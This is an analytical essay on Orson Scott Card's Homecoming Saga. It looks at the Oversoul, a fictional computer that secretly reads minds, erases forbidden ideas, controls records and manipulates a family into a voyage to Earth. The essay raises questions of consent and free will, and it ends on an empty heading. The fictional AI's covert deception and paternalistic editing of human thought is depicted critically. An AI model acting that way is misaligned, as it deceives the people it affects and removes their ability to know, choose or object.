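# The Oversoul in Orson Scott Card's Homecoming Saga: the Computer That Guards the Planet Harmony

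## The five novels and the planet Harmony

The Homecoming Saga is a series of five science fiction novels by the American writer Orson Scott Card. It takes place forty million years in the future, first on a planet called Harmony and later on Earth. The story centres on the Oversoul, a computer linked to a network of satellites. The first settlers of Harmony left it in charge of their descendants, who pray to it. When the story opens, the Oversoul is wearing out, and it picks one extended family to carry it back to Earth in search of help.

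Card was born in Washington state in 1951 and served a mission for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in Brazil in the early 1970s. Before the series began, his novels *Ender's Game* and *Speaker for the Dead* had each won the Hugo and the Nebula, science fiction's top two prizes. According to his Barnes & Noble biography, he is the only author to win both in consecutive years. *The Memory of Earth* appeared in 1992. Bibliographies usually list *The Call of Earth* under 1992 too, though Kirkus Reviews gave its publication date as January 1993. *The Ships of Earth* followed in 1994, and *Earthfall* and *Earthborn* both in 1995.

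Card planned five volumes from the start, under somewhat different titles. *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism*, a review in the journal *Dialogue* of the first book, lists four sequels, with *The Promise of Earth* as the second volume and *The People of Earth* as the last. Of the four, only *The Ships of Earth* kept its title. Kirkus Reviews praised the scenes with children in *The Memory of Earth* but found the ancient computer and its "far-fetched Earth connection" unconvincing.

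### What the founders wanted

Humans left Earth after their wars had made it uninhabitable, and they settled some forty other planets. The founders of Harmony did not want to repeat the mistake. According to Macmillan's extract from *Earthfall* (Chapter 1), their starships landed at a place called Vusadka. They planted crops south of the landing field and then moved away, sealing the ships against air and weather in case their descendants ever wanted them. They also left a master computer, which their descendants call the Oversoul. According to the same chapter, more than a million generations lived on Harmony, whereas civilisation on Earth had lasted fewer than ten thousand years.

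According to the publisher's description in Open Library (2009), the Oversoul has "one overriding command", to guard the people of Harmony against the dangers that destroyed humankind on Earth and elsewhere. Publishers Weekly, reviewing *The Ships of Earth*, writes that the founders created the computer to keep the colonists at a fairly low level of technology. The Oversoul mostly leaves people's tempers alone, so they can still rob a caravan or seize a neighbour's town. But it stops them from inventing fast long-distance travel and instant communication, without which no army can make war on a whole planet. It does this partly by blocking, which means distracting people from forbidden ideas until they forget them. Blocking works because the founders altered the colonists' genes so that the computer could reach their minds.

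The synopsis that accompanies Worlds Without End's extract from *The Memory of Earth* overstates Harmony's peace when it claims there is no war there at all. In the chapter it introduces, a young trader comes home and reports that he has probably shot a robber dead. The second novel opens with a general who kills the headmen of a dozen villages in a morning and goes to be purified in a tabernacle that evening. The Oversoul is already failing by then, which may account for some of the bloodshed, but its makers never designed it to abolish violence.

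*Earthfall* calls Vusadka the place where the Oversoul "actually lived." The Oversoul watches and reaches people through satellites. Blurbs for the first book place it in orbit, but the novel is the stronger source.

Forty million years of this have left Harmony with an odd mix of technology. There are no cars or wagons, and a trading caravan takes 128 days to travel from the city of Basilica to a jungle town and back. Yet a disabled boy can float about his father's courtyard on devices that lift his limbs, and hunters carry the pulse, a light weapon that recharges in the sun. Nafai, the hero, is startled to hear that his brother has fired one at a person. In the third novel, a geneticist crosses the desert by camel with boxes of seeds and embryos and a computer that will link to the city's computer once she is close enough.

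The story starts in Basilica, where women own the property and govern the city. Couples renew or drop their marriage contracts each year. A boy of fourteen may no longer sleep in his mother's house if she boards girls as pupils.

### A god whose nature is secret

Everyone on Harmony already knows that the Oversoul exists. Women worship it as a goddess and men as a god. On the first page of the first novel, Nafai kneels by his sleeping mat, slaps his bare thighs and chest, offers the pain to the Oversoul and puts his bedding away, giving the ritual about as much thought as washing. The women of Basilica have a holy lake that no man may visit, and when Nafai breaks that rule they are ready to put him to death. They honour as Waterseer a girl whose dreams, as they believe, come from the Oversoul.

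The worshippers don't know that their deity is a machine built by people much like themselves, or that it alters what they think. Their ignorance of the blocking is more serious, because people who have forgotten an idea can't notice that it is missing. Even those closest to the Oversoul don't know these things at first. By the fourth novel the Waterseer knows what it is, and she tells it during a quarrel, "And to think I once thought of you as...as a god."

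### The people

Most of the main characters belong to one household or marry into it.

- Nafai, fourteen when the story begins, hears the Oversoul unusually well and has trouble knowing when to stop talking.
- Issib, his full brother, is the one who floats. He is a scholar with a dry wit.
- Elemak, their half-brother and the eldest, leads caravans and takes naturally to command. He never forgives Nafai for being the Oversoul's choice.
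- Mebbekew, the second half-brother, is a would-be actor and a tireless seducer who sides with Elemak.
- Volemak, father of all four, is a rich trader in exotic plants. Basilica knows him by his title, the Wetchik.
- Rasa, Volemak's wife and the mother of Nafai and Issib, runs the most respected school in the city.
- Luet, a pupil in Rasa's house, is the Waterseer. She marries Nafai.
- Hushidh, Luet's older sister, sees the loyalties between people as cords of light, and can sometimes cut a weak one with a few words. She marries Issib.
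- Shedemei, another of Rasa's former pupils, is the geneticist on the camel, and would much rather be in her laboratory.
- Zdorab keeps the archives of Gaballufix and later becomes Shedemei's husband.
- Gaballufix, Elemak's other half-brother and once Rasa's husband, is a political boss with soldiers of his own.
- Moozh, in full General Vozmuzhalnoy Vozmozhno, commands an army of the Gorayni, a conquering empire. His name, like many on Harmony, comes from Russian.

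### The story

*The Memory of Earth* starts with a vision of destruction that the Oversoul sends to Volemak on the road to Basilica. Gaballufix, who is pulling the city into a foreign war, plots to murder Volemak, who takes his four sons into the desert. Volemak then learns that they must go back for the Index, the device people use to question the Oversoul and search its memory. Gaballufix has the Index and will not sell it. Nafai finds him drunk in the street, kills him on the Oversoul's orders, takes the Index and brings Zdorab with him.

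In *The Call of Earth*, the brothers return to Basilica to find wives. Riots have broken out in the city, and Moozh crosses the desert with a thousand men, restores order and stays as its ruler. He plans to marry Hushidh to tie himself to the city, but at the ceremony her long-absent mother announces that Hushidh is his daughter. He lets the family go. Basilica later falls, and its people scatter across the planet.

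*The Ships of Earth* follows sixteen travellers, eight men and eight women, through years of wandering. Men take over the leadership from women, lifelong marriage replaces the yearly contract, and Elemak keeps wanting to turn back. After the group has lived for eight years in a village called Dostatok, Nafai finds the starships at Vusadka. The Oversoul gives him the cloak of the starmaster, which links him closely to the computer and heals his wounds.

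In *Earthfall* the family builds one working ship out of several, names it *Basilica* and takes a copy of the Oversoul aboard. Both factions secretly plan to wake early from the voyage's long sleep and win over the children. On Earth the family finds two intelligent species that have evolved since humans left: the angels, who resemble large bats, and the diggers, who resemble large rats. Nafai's people live mainly among the angels and Elemak's among the diggers. When Volemak dies, Nafai's followers move north and found a nation.

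*Earthborn* takes place five centuries later. Shedemei, now wearing the cloak, is the only traveller still alive, and she sleeps most of the time aboard the orbiting ship. The Oversoul came to find the Keeper of Earth, the unexplained intelligence on which its makers modelled it, but has not yet succeeded. Shedemei goes down to the planet, opens a school and helps to prevent a political disaster among Nafai's descendants.

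The plot follows the Book of Mormon, the Latter-day Saint scripture in which the prophet Lehi leads his family out of Jerusalem and across the sea to a promised land. *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism* found all the essential elements of the scripture's opening chapters in the first novel, with Nafai in the place of Lehi's son Nephi.

### Did anyone agree to this?

At the start of *Earthfall*, Hushidh watches the others repair the ships and reflects that the Oversoul "had bent and manipulated all their lives" to bring them there. She is often glad of its attention but sometimes resents that it never left them to work out their own lives.

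Her resentment is about consent, which requires that a person know what is being asked, be able to refuse, and decide without interference in their thinking. The same three tests can be applied to anyone who serves the Oversoul.

The first question covers both who is asking and why. A woman who obeys her goddess has not agreed to obey a computer, even if the order is word for word the same. On the second, a right to refuse means little to someone who has nowhere else to go. The third is the hardest to satisfy on Harmony, since the Oversoul can send people dreams or make them lose a thought. Its influence also starts before birth. According to the Kirkus Reviews review of *The Ships of Earth*, it has been breeding humans who can communicate with it directly, which is why the family can hear it.

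The answers are mixed for Shedemei. In Barnes & Noble's extract, the third novel, *The Ships of Earth*, opens with her fuming on her camel because she "had never agreed to join this half-mad expedition". She had packed the seeds and embryos herself, as a favour to Rasa, and knew they were for restoring life on Earth, but packing them did not commit her to the journey. She could still refuse, at least that day, since she reckons that alone she might be home before dark. She stays because she knows that nobody else in the party could bring those species back to life. The Oversoul had also sent her a dream in which she floated over a desert, scattering seeds, and watched it turn to forest. When she tells Rasa "I didn't ask for it," Rasa replies that none of them did.

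Rasa sorts the travellers by their reasons for going. She, Nafai, Luet and Hushidh came "willingly...more or less". Elemak, Mebbekew and her own two daughters are there because of "stupid and vile decisions", and others because they are married to someone who is going. Only Shedemei came solely because of a dream and her loyalty to an old teacher. The list is fair, but it leaves out the Oversoul's part in the events that left the others so few choices.

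The two women then disagree over a similar but smaller matter. Both see that sixteen people in a desert cannot cope with Basilica's yearly marriages, with their jealousies and changes of partner. Rasa wants to keep the new rule of lifelong marriage quiet until they reach Volemak's camp, when it will be "far too late for them to turn back". Shedemei suggests that people who want to leave should perhaps be free to do so. Rasa replies that they are no longer free, because the colony cannot succeed without them. She adds that keeping quiet will save their lives, because the Oversoul has shown that Basilica will be destroyed, and the people most likely to go back are those who believe least in its visions.

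She turns out to be right about Basilica. She argues, much as the founders did, that people who cannot see a danger should not be left to choose it. Shedemei accepts most of the facts but is still furious. She thinks people have a right to choose even their own destruction, and that an honest leader would state the rule and let each of them stay or go. The chance to go does not last. A few nights into the journey, Elemak explains to Rasa that exile in the desert is another form of execution.

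Shedemei ends the quarrel by saying, "Aunt Rasa, you are not the Oversoul," and riding on ahead. Her rebuke leaves open whether the Oversoul has any better right to decide for people who do not know what it is.

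## How the Oversoul keeps dangerous inventions out of people's minds

The Oversoul decides what everyone on Harmony may invent. It intervenes when someone first thinks of a banned machine, and that person never finds out. It doesn't publish a list of banned machines or punish anyone for building one.

### From the first thought to the forgetting

The Oversoul's ability to block ideas depends on a change the founders made to their own genes. Their descendants inherited the change, so the Oversoul can reach every mind on the planet from birth. The blurb on Goodreads' *Homecoming: Harmony* page, for a one-volume edition of the first three novels, says the change lets people receive the computer's transmissions. IGC Publishing's review of *The Memory of Earth* adds that it lets the computer influence people as well as speak to them.

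The Oversoul affects everyone's thinking, even if they never hear its voice, and most people cannot tell when it is doing so. Nafai and Luet hear it clearly, while Elemak does not respond to its voice at all. The Oversoul can still make a man lose a thought even if he has never had a vision and thinks his father a fool for having one.

The Oversoul also has to know what people are thinking, since it can't interrupt an idea it hasn't noticed. In Macmillan's extract from *Earthfall*, Luet is quarrelling aloud with it one night when her daughter calls through the door to ask whom she is talking to. Luet sends the girl back to bed and continues part of the quarrel in her head. She tells the Oversoul that she talks aloud because her thoughts are clearer that way, but it evidently follows her silent thoughts too. Levi, a reader who reviewed the first novel on the book site BookWyrm, remarks that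 Card never explains how it gets into people's minds.

When the Oversoul notices a forbidden idea, it makes the person easy to distract so that they forget it. For example, a trader on the road to Basilica who is sick of loading camels every morning might begin to picture a platform on wheels that one animal could pull. The Oversoul picks up the thought. He might then remember a debt or start wondering about supper, and by the time he looks at the camels again, he has forgotten the platform. He wouldn't find this odd, because everybody loses their train of thought several times a day.

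A law against wagons would be much weaker than keeping the idea out of people's minds, because the law would have to mention wagons. Someone could read it, wonder what a wagon was and build one.

The Oversoul may be able to block plans as it blocks inventions. In Barnes & Noble's extract from *The Ships of Earth*, Rasa assures Shedemei that if any marauders so much as think of coming near the caravan, the Oversoul "will make them forget the idea". This is only Rasa's belief, though she knows the Oversoul better than most people do. Shedemei thinks Elemak, who has met robbers on the road, was right to scold the two women just beforehand for laughing too loudly, and she says the Oversoul's record of keeping them out of danger is far from perfect.

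Blocking has a drawback that a law would not have. The trader doesn't know that he had a forbidden idea, so he doesn't become wary of wagons or warn his children about them. Next week somebody in another town will think of the same platform. The Oversoul has to keep blocking the same few inventions for as long as it wants the planet to go without them.

### Records and forbidden places

An idea can outlive the person who had it if it is written down, so the Oversoul also controls Harmony's records. The synopsis on Worlds Without End mentions its "control of the data banks" alongside its interference with thoughts. The Oversoul records everything that happens on the planet.

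The Index lets people question the Oversoul and search its memory, but even there, blocks and loops in the Oversoul's programming keep some of that memory closed to them. Zdorab, who kept Gaballufix's archives before he joined the travellers, becomes the best of them at finding ways around these obstacles because he looks for back doors.

The Oversoul's control of minds and its control of records support each other. Without control of records, every old drawing of a cart would give somebody the idea again, and the Oversoul would have to distract each new reader. But people could also invent the cart without seeing a drawing, so it has to guard minds as well. Neither kind of control is much use when someone finds a real machine, so the Oversoul also keeps people away from certain places. According to *Earthfall*, it kept all humans far from the large island where the founders had left their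 starships.

### What people may build

According to Goodreads, the founders wanted their descendants to know and use science, but never to develop the transport systems and high-tech weapons that they could use to destroy themselves. The Oversoul therefore judges an invention by what people could do with it, regardless of how advanced it is. Harmony also lacks gunpowder, according to a reader's notes on a University of Michigan web page, and biological weapons and easy flight between cities, according to IGC Publishing.

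| Purpose | What people have | What the Oversoul keeps from them |
|---|---|---|
| Travel and transport | Camels; floats that move a disabled boy's limbs | Wagons, cars, aircraft |
| Communication | Computers that link to a city's computer from nearby | Instant communication over long distances |
| Weapons | Bows; the pulse | Gunpowder, biological weapons, other weapons of mass destruction |

The pulse looks like the exception. It resembles a rifle, and its owner can turn it down far enough to cook meat or up far enough to blast a man to pieces at close quarters. But it reaches only about a quarter as far as a good Gorayni bow, so soldiers with pulses would have to cross open ground under arrows before they could shoot. When the battery wears out, the owner throws the weapon away. People on Harmony can manufacture a pulse but don't know how to repair one, so they seem to have kept the instructions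 for making it without understanding much about how it works.

The floats also have a limited range, and outside Basilica and the area around the starships, Issib has to use a chair. Shedemei's computer can guide her home only once she is close enough for it to connect to the city. Whether or not the Oversoul imposed these limits, they suit its purpose, since nobody can use floats to move an army across a desert or command one through a computer that loses its connection a few hours from the city.

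Genetics is harder to explain. Shedemei is a brilliant geneticist who can revive many species from stored seeds and embryos, and that knowledge seems uncomfortably close to what someone would need to make biological weapons. The Oversoul lets her work because it can interrupt a single application without suppressing the whole science. An ordinary government that feared biological weapons couldn't do that, so it would have to restrict laboratories, materials or training, which would hinder a good deal of harmless work.

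### Why a wagon counts as a weapon

The Oversoul allows a weapon that can blow a man apart but forbids carts. According to IGC Publishing, this is because people could use wagons to move equipment for war. Card titled the fifth chapter of *The Memory of Earth* "Wheels".

An army on foot and its pack animals eat as they march, so the farther they go, the less of their load is left at the end. Wagons let an army go farther, and lorries and aircraft extend its range much more. Slow messages also limit how far away an army can fight. A general whose orders travelled at the pace of Elemak's 128-day caravan would wait four months to hear whether anyone had carried them out. A lone rider would be faster, but not fast enough for one person to direct a war on two continents.

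An army under these limits can still burn a town, and may even build an empire, as the Gorayni have done. But it can't reach everyone, so wars on Harmony stay small enough for other people to survive. The Oversoul also keeps a murderer from getting a biological weapon or flying to another city to escape arrest, but it does not stop him from killing, as IGC Publishing notes.

The synopsis on Worlds Without End wrongly claims that there is no war on Harmony. It correctly states that the planet has no weapons of mass destruction, but its claim that no technology there could lead to weapons of war is false, since a hunter's pulse can already kill a man. It also describes men as only now "beginning to think about power, wealth, and conquest", although the planet already has wealthy traders and a conquering empire.

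The Goodreads blurb is closer to the novels when it says that peace had long reigned in Basilica. Shedemei remembers that women had always been safe there. But the peace did not extend far beyond the city. Less than a day's ride from the gates, Elemak warns her and Rasa that anyone who hears them laughing might rape, rob and kill them.

### The odds of lasting forty million years

Some arithmetic shows why the founders might have thought all this necessary. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from Card.

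If every century has the same small chance, *p*, of a war that ends civilisation, the chance of getting through one century is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* centuries in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, a civilisation has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 centuries, and on average it lasts ten thousand years. Civilisation on Card's Earth lasted slightly less than that. Over 1,000 centuries the chance of survival falls to about 0.004%, or 1 in 23,000. Humans settled some forty worlds, but if each ran the same risk independently, the chance that at least one would still have a civilisation after 1,000 centuries would be only about 1 in 580.

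Harmony has lasted forty million years, or 400,000 centuries. For a planet to have an even chance of lasting that long, its risk of destruction per century, *p*, must satisfy (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = ½, which makes *p* about 1 in 577,000. For a 90% chance, *p* must be about 1 in 3.8 million. Treaties and good sense might cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% per century, but a world with that lower risk would last 100,000 years on average, one four-hundredth as long as Harmony has.

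On these assumptions, the founders needed something that would reduce the risk almost to zero and keep it there. People tire of their rules or elect someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and no human institution has lasted even a thousand centuries. This is a strong argument for a machine that keeps enforcing the same rules. It is also a strong argument for stopping weapons at the stage of ideas, because once people know how to make a bomb, someone has to prevent them from making it in every century that follows.

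But the calculation assumes that the risk never changes. If it instead starts at 1% and halves every thousand years, because people slowly get better at living together, the chance of never having the final war is about 86%. So the outcome depends heavily on whether people improve. The founders seem to have hoped they would. According to IGC Publishing, they vowed not to return to Earth until humans had tamed the instincts that ruined it. On this reading, the Oversoul was there to keep everyone alive in the meantime.

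After more than a million generations, there is little sign that blocking dangerous inventions has made people more peaceful. Gaballufix plots murder, Moozh wants to rule Basilica, and Elemak never gives up the idea of killing his brother. Blocking may be partly to blame, because people learn to handle a danger by knowing about it, arguing over it and sometimes getting hurt, and the Oversoul has prevented this on Harmony. The Oversoul has also guided human breeding, but to produce people who could hear it better rather than people who were slower to anger.

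### What the people give up

To show how long this has gone on, IGC Publishing points out that someone born at the start of the twentieth century could have known the car as a novelty and lived to see people split the atom and walk on the moon. After 400,000 centuries, Harmony's traders still use camels. Levi calls the planet's condition "stasis", which describes its machines better than its customs. Cities and religions have come and gone there, and Basilica, with its yearly marriages and its ban on men owning property, is one of a great many temporary arrangements.

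The ban also blocks useful inventions. A wagon that could supply an army could also take grain to a starving town, and instant communication would help a general but also a doctor warning the next valley about a plague. The founders presumably knew this and accepted it. But over forty million years, the famines and plagues that better transport might have relieved must have killed an enormous number of people, though nobody on Harmony could count them.

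People have also lost their history. They no longer remember the catastrophe that made the founders leave Earth, or the lesson the founders drew from it, so they do not know what the Oversoul is protecting them from.

IGC Publishing reports the Oversoul's defence that it does not interfere with free will and limits only the damage people can do. This defence has some merit, since a murderer on Harmony still chooses to murder and can be held responsible for it, and nobody has a right to a biological weapon. But it justifies limits on deeds better than limits on thoughts. The trader with the platform may only have wanted to rest his camels, and he lost the chance to choose before he had done anything he could be held responsible for. According to the review, the novel does not settle whether people on Harmony have free will. The murderer could well have it, but it is hard to say the same of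 the trader.

In *Earthfall*, Hushidh suspects that when one of their children is stubborn, her husband Issib privately thinks he needs to find the error in the child's programming, while she believes she is watching "a soul inventing itself". The Oversoul, itself a program, treats the inventiveness of a whole planet much as she thinks Issib would treat a stubborn child.

The people of Harmony also have no way to object to the Oversoul's blocking of ideas. A Basilican who dislikes her city's marriage laws can complain or move away, but she can't campaign for wagons, because she can't keep the idea of a wagon in her head long enough to make a speech. The founders could have objected, since they knew what they were doing when they altered their own genes, but they also made the choice for every later generation. If the Oversoul blocks something harmless by mistake, nobody will ever point it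 out, because the people who thought of it will have forgotten it.

By the fourth novel, Luet knows what she is talking to, and she says its view is so long that it hardly notices how it ruins the lives of "little mayflies like us". She is angry about something else at the time, but her complaint also applies to blocking. The Oversoul has been making people lose afternoons, as the trader did, for forty million years, and on that scale one lost afternoon is insignificant.

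### How the Oversoul wears out

The Oversoul's makers apparently designed it to last twenty million years, and it has run for twice that. According to Levi, its computing power comes from satellites that have been falling out of the sky for millions of years. The synopsis on Worlds Without End adds that the Oversoul can no longer reach parts of its memory and that its power supply is partly breaking down. As a result, according to Goodreads, it is losing the ability to communicate with people and control them.

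In *Earthfall*, Luet hears the Oversoul far more easily at Vusadka, its home, than she ever did in Basilica, so the strength of the signal seems to depend on where the listener is. If so, each lost satellite would leave some people harder to reach. The Oversoul has also bred people who hear it better, but this gives it only a few excellent listeners and doesn't help it suppress an idea in millions of others.

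This decay probably weakens blocking more than anything else the Oversoul does. The Oversoul can send a vision to one man on a road whenever it has the strength, but it has to catch forbidden ideas everywhere, all the time. If one blacksmith keeps the idea of a wagon long enough to build one, his neighbours can learn the idea just by looking at it, and the Oversoul must then distract the whole market.

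The Oversoul's blocks are already failing early in the series. Gaballufix tries to take Basilica into the kind of foreign war that the blocks should have kept out of his mind. In the second novel, Moozh has won control of his army with forbidden technology. According to Hachette New Zealand's description of *The Memory of Earth*, "catastrophic war" will break out within a thousand years unless the Oversoul can be repaired.

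That forecast is much worse than the 1% per century in the example above. If a war within ten centuries is 99% certain, the average risk is about 37% per century. Card's Earth lasted for nearly ten thousand years with no guardian, so Harmony without its guardian may be in more danger than Earth ever was. One possible reason is that the Oversoul's protection has left people badly prepared to live without it, since they would reinvent their old weapons with the same tempers and no memory of what those weapons had done.

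The Oversoul can't repair itself, so it settles on a voyage to Earth as the remedy. According to the description on Open Library, this means somebody on Harmony must regain the knowledge of space travel. To save its system of blocking, the Oversoul has to make an exception for the kind of knowledge its makers most wanted to keep from people. According to the same description, even a computer worshipped as a god can't guarantee that people will use knowledge only as it intends.

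The exception also forces the Oversoul to behave differently. Card begins the prologue of *The Call of Earth*, as LibraryThing records, by stating that the master computer "was not designed to interfere so directly in human affairs". The Oversoul has edited people's thoughts for forty million years, but blocking an idea doesn't require anyone to act. The trader loses one idea and otherwise goes on with his life, serving no purpose of the Oversoul's beyond keeping the peace. Now the Oversoul needs particular people to leave their homes and do particular things so that a starship can fly, and it can't bring that about by making them forget.

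The Oversoul needs some people to think about what it has always hidden. Issib and Nafai start without its permission. While studying, Issib realises that something is keeping certain ideas out of people's heads, and the two of them try to think those ideas anyway.

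## Nafai, Issib, Volemak and Luet learn what their god is

Issib and Nafai make their discovery while their family is already quarrelling about the Oversoul. In *La memoria de la Tierra*, the Spanish edition of the first novel (Card, 1993), the start of the quarrel takes a single day. Volemak has a vision before dawn and tells his family about it in the morning, and by the afternoon a theatre in Basilica is rehearsing a satire on it.

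Nobody in the family knows for certain what the Oversoul is. Until he was five, Nafai thought it was his father. At eight he dreamed of writing something so good that it would go up to the sky for the Oversoul to share with people in other cities, so by then he evidently thought of it as a kind of library. His mother, Rasa, complains that men like to pretend it is asleep, or that it is only a machine that collects people's transmissions and sends them on to the libraries. It is a machine, but the men who say this don't know that it also reads and edits their minds.

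### What Volemak saw

Volemak had gone into the desert the day before to meditate. On the way home, between moonset and dawn, he felt a strong need to leave the path, although he knew it was unwise. Behind a large rock he saw Basilica in flames, and he hurried towards it to see whether Rasa was safe. Then the city vanished, leaving a column of fire on the bare rock. It was so hot that he felt it burn him, though it left no mark on his clothes. It rose slowly, then faster, until it looked like a star crossing the sky and disappeared.

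Volemak hears from the Oversoul before his son Nafai does, although Kirkus Reviews describes it as contacting Nafai first. Volemak goes straight to Rasa's house in the city. She brings in their sons, Nafai and Issib, and two of her pupils, Luet and Hushidh, and Volemak asks Luet, who is twelve, for an explanation.

Issib favors a daydream as the explanation. He says dreams are random scraps of memory that the brain later joins into a story. Nafai agrees and is furious to see his father, one of the most respected men in Basilica, taking instruction from a child.

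### How a message becomes words and pictures

Luet refuses to tell Volemak what the vision means. She says that if the Oversoul sent it and wanted him to understand it, it also sent the meaning, and he just isn't used to noticing.

Luet explains that the Oversoul puts knowledge straight into the mind, without language. People receive far more than they can understand, and understand more than they can put into words. The hearer's brain then supplies pictures to make sense of what it already knows. So she asks Volemak whether he recognised the burning city by its shape or knew it was Basilica before he saw it. He shuts his eyes and decides that he knew before he looked, and that he knew even earlier that Rasa and his sons were in danger. Luet is satisfied that the vision was true, because the understanding came before the picture.

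Luet then gets Volemak to correct his own interpretation. He has just said that he wanted to warn people to leave the city. She stares at him silently until he realises, to his surprise, that this is wrong. He was supposed to tell them to go back to the Oversoul's old laws, or the place would burn. When she asks which place, he first says Basilica, then realises that the warning was about the whole planet. His mind had pictured the city because he had seen it from that spot a thousand times.

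Within a few minutes, the message has changed from an order to leave Basilica into a prophecy about the end of the world. Luet has also had a vision, in which blood and ash covered the holy lake. She suggests that she and Volemak may not have seen the same thing, though on her theory they could have received the same warning and pictured it differently.

Nafai reasonably objects that Luet asks questions without saying what the right answer would be, so she can call whatever his father replies the voice of the Oversoul. Volemak answers that he saw the fire, and that Luet wasn't on the road to tell him what to feel. This is a fair reason for Volemak to believe it, and he admits that it can't convince Nafai. But it doesn't show that Luet's questions left his memory of the road unchanged.

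One exchange supports Nafai more than he notices. Luet asks Volemak how he felt when he gave the mistaken version, and he says that he felt nothing and his head was empty. She replies "stupid", which he takes as an insult. She means that he felt stupid, and that this was how he knew he was wrong. Volemak supposes so. This gives him a way to tell the Oversoul's meaning from his own mistakes, but he has only the word of Luet, who is twelve, that the feeling means what she says.

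Even if she is right, feeling stupid is a poor signal. People feel stupid for many reasons, and someone with a good idea may feel stupid just because nobody else has had it. If the Oversoul rejects an idea by making it feel foolish, the person will find it very hard to tell that rejection from their own good sense.

The correction looks odd in light of later events, because Basilica does fall and Volemak does lead his family out of it, much as in the version he rejected in Rasa's house. Perhaps the message contained both meanings, which would fit Luet's belief that people receive more than they can grasp. If so, a hearer can correctly recognize that the Oversoul has spoken and still reject part of the message.

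Luet's own messages raise the same difficulty. That morning she had told Nafai that Eiadh, the girl he is in love with, would offer herself to him and that he would turn her down. Eiadh later marries Elemak, and Nafai marries Luet. Luet shows no sign of liking Nafai at the time of the prophecy, so it would be unfair to call it wishful, but even she cannot check how much of it came from the Oversoul.

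### Nafai finds that his thoughts are not private

When Luet catches Nafai's sleeve one morning, he thinks of her with disgust as a bastard, the child of one of the holy women who wander naked into the city from the desert. She tells him that he is the bastard and walks off. Several hours later, in the street, he realises that he had never said the word aloud.

Nafai concludes that the Oversoul not only puts thoughts into people's heads but also takes thoughts out and passes them on to others, including people he can't stand. He wonders whether his father's next vision will be about his fantasies of Eiadh or, worse, whether his mother will have that vision.

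It reminds Nafai of a holiday when he was five. He had played happily in the waves with his father and brothers, but the next morning he went into the sea alone. He swam well and was only a few metres out, but he panicked at the thought that something so large could carry him off, and he ran back to dry sand and cried. Now he has nowhere to run, and he can't think of a way to hide his thoughts from the Oversoul without hiding them from himself. So he decides to find out what the Oversoul is and what it wants with his family, and if possible to make it leave him alone.

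Volemak's visions bring him to the Oversoul as a servant. Nafai begins as someone with a complaint about it.

### The idea that nobody kept

That evening the brothers talk in the kitchen about wagons. Gaballufix has made a deal with Potokgavan, a seafaring power that expects to fight the Gorayni. Basilica's men will build two hundred war wagons for Potokgavan's soldiers, using Potokgavan's design, and the payment will also cover two hundred wagons for themselves. Elemak is more excited than Nafai has seen him in years, and says one man with two horses and a wagon can move as much as twelve men with twenty horses. But Volemak has spoken against the plan before their clan's council, because the Oversoul's old laws forbid wheels except in gears and toys.

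Harmony has a religious law about wheels, as well as a computer that distracts people from them. Elemak says people have known about wagons for thousands of years but nobody has ever built one, which he blames on superstition.

His explanation is weak, because Basilicans are not especially obedient and a wagon would have made any trader rich. If a religious law had been the only obstacle, someone would surely have broken it in all that time. Something stronger must have stopped them, and it has now weakened so much that Elemak can calculate the profits he would make from wagons.

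Issib, who has lately been spending all his time in the computer room at Rasa's school, discovers through his studies that people keep forgetting certain ideas because something is removing them from their minds. A reader's notes on a University of Michigan web page also mention that he and Nafai learn things from the computer library. A scholar probably has a better chance than a trader of noticing that ideas are being removed, because a trader's forgotten idea leaves no trace, while someone who works with records may find signs that he or somebody else pursued the same idea before and dropped it for no reason.

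Earlier the same day, Nafai may have briefly experienced blocking. Alone on his mother's porch after the family meeting, he was tempted to go to the edge and look at the valley that men may not see. As he was about to move, his mind wandered, and he hesitated, confused, forgetting for a moment what he had meant to do. Then he lost interest and went indoors. Card never says that the Oversoul caused this. Nafai was upset, and several boys he knows claim to have looked at the valley without any trouble. But the episode follows the usual course of blocking, from distraction to forgetting, and Nafai thinks no more about it.

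A person affected this way just stops caring, without pain or any sense that someone is opposing him. Resistance is peculiar because the brothers have to fight their own lack of interest, which they do by deliberately holding on to ideas they would normally let go.

Knowing that the blocking exists helps Nafai and Issib a great deal. Most people learn nothing from losing their train of thought, but the brothers can take it as a sign that they were getting close to something forbidden. Working together also helps, because when one drifts off, the other may still remember what they were talking about and bring him back.

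They continue until the Oversoul stops resisting them and begins to work with them. Nafai starts to hear its voice in his mind, and he and Issib learn that the Oversoul itself is in danger.

### Why the Oversoul changes course

By the time the brothers defy it, the Oversoul has already decided that it needs human help. In the prologue of the first novel, it draws power from the sun and information from its satellites, its memory and the minds of five hundred million people. It does not fear its own end, because it has no self to lose, but it fears that it will become too weak to do its job and that within a few millennia people will again have weapons that can lay waste to a planet. The publishers' descriptions give a shorter deadline of a thousand years.

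The Oversoul does not know what to do about this. It can still draw conclusions, but it can't trust them, which is a symptom of its decay. It needs advice or reprogramming, or perhaps a more complex machine should replace it. The only reliable advice is far away. Long ago it could have travelled there by itself, but it has deteriorated even inside the stasis field that was meant to preserve it.

This is strong evidence that the Oversoul has no other options. It also explains why the Oversoul would tell two boys about its weakness, since it can't ask people to solve a problem it hides from them.

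There is some evidence that the Oversoul was also testing them. Before sending any visions, it spends two weeks going through its records and judging how useful each living person might be. It finds most of them too stupid or too dull, and only a few of those who can still receive its messages are in a position to help. It settles on a handful of people in Basilica and sends them data and instructions from one of its best surviving satellites. In Macmillan's *Earthfall*, Hushidh reflects that it chose everyone in the travelling party for their "particular sensitivity to the mental communications of the Oversoul". Nafai and Issib therefore come from a household that it is already watching closely. Their stubbornness might have shown it how long they would hold out against resistance, which its records could not show and which is hard to judge by reading a person's mind.

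But the prologue makes a planned test unlikely, because the computer there is frightened and indecisive and can't rely on its own judgement. It may well have learned something about the brothers from their resistance without planning for them to resist.

It is less clear that Nafai and Issib persuaded the Oversoul of anything. The change followed their defiance, which is some evidence that they did. But they could not have talked it into seeking human help, because it had chosen its helpers before they began. At most they changed its mind about how to treat those helpers. It had sent Volemak a vision that left him not knowing what was speaking to him or why, but it couldn't treat Nafai and Issib that way once they had noticed it at work.

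The simplest explanation for why the Oversoul resisted the brothers, even though it wanted their family's help, is that its makers told it to block dangerous ideas in everyone and it had not made an exception for its recruits. Its lack of options best explains why it wants allies, and the brothers' defiance explains why it stops hiding from these two in particular. It may also have stopped resisting them to save its little remaining strength for better uses.

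### Living with a god that is a machine

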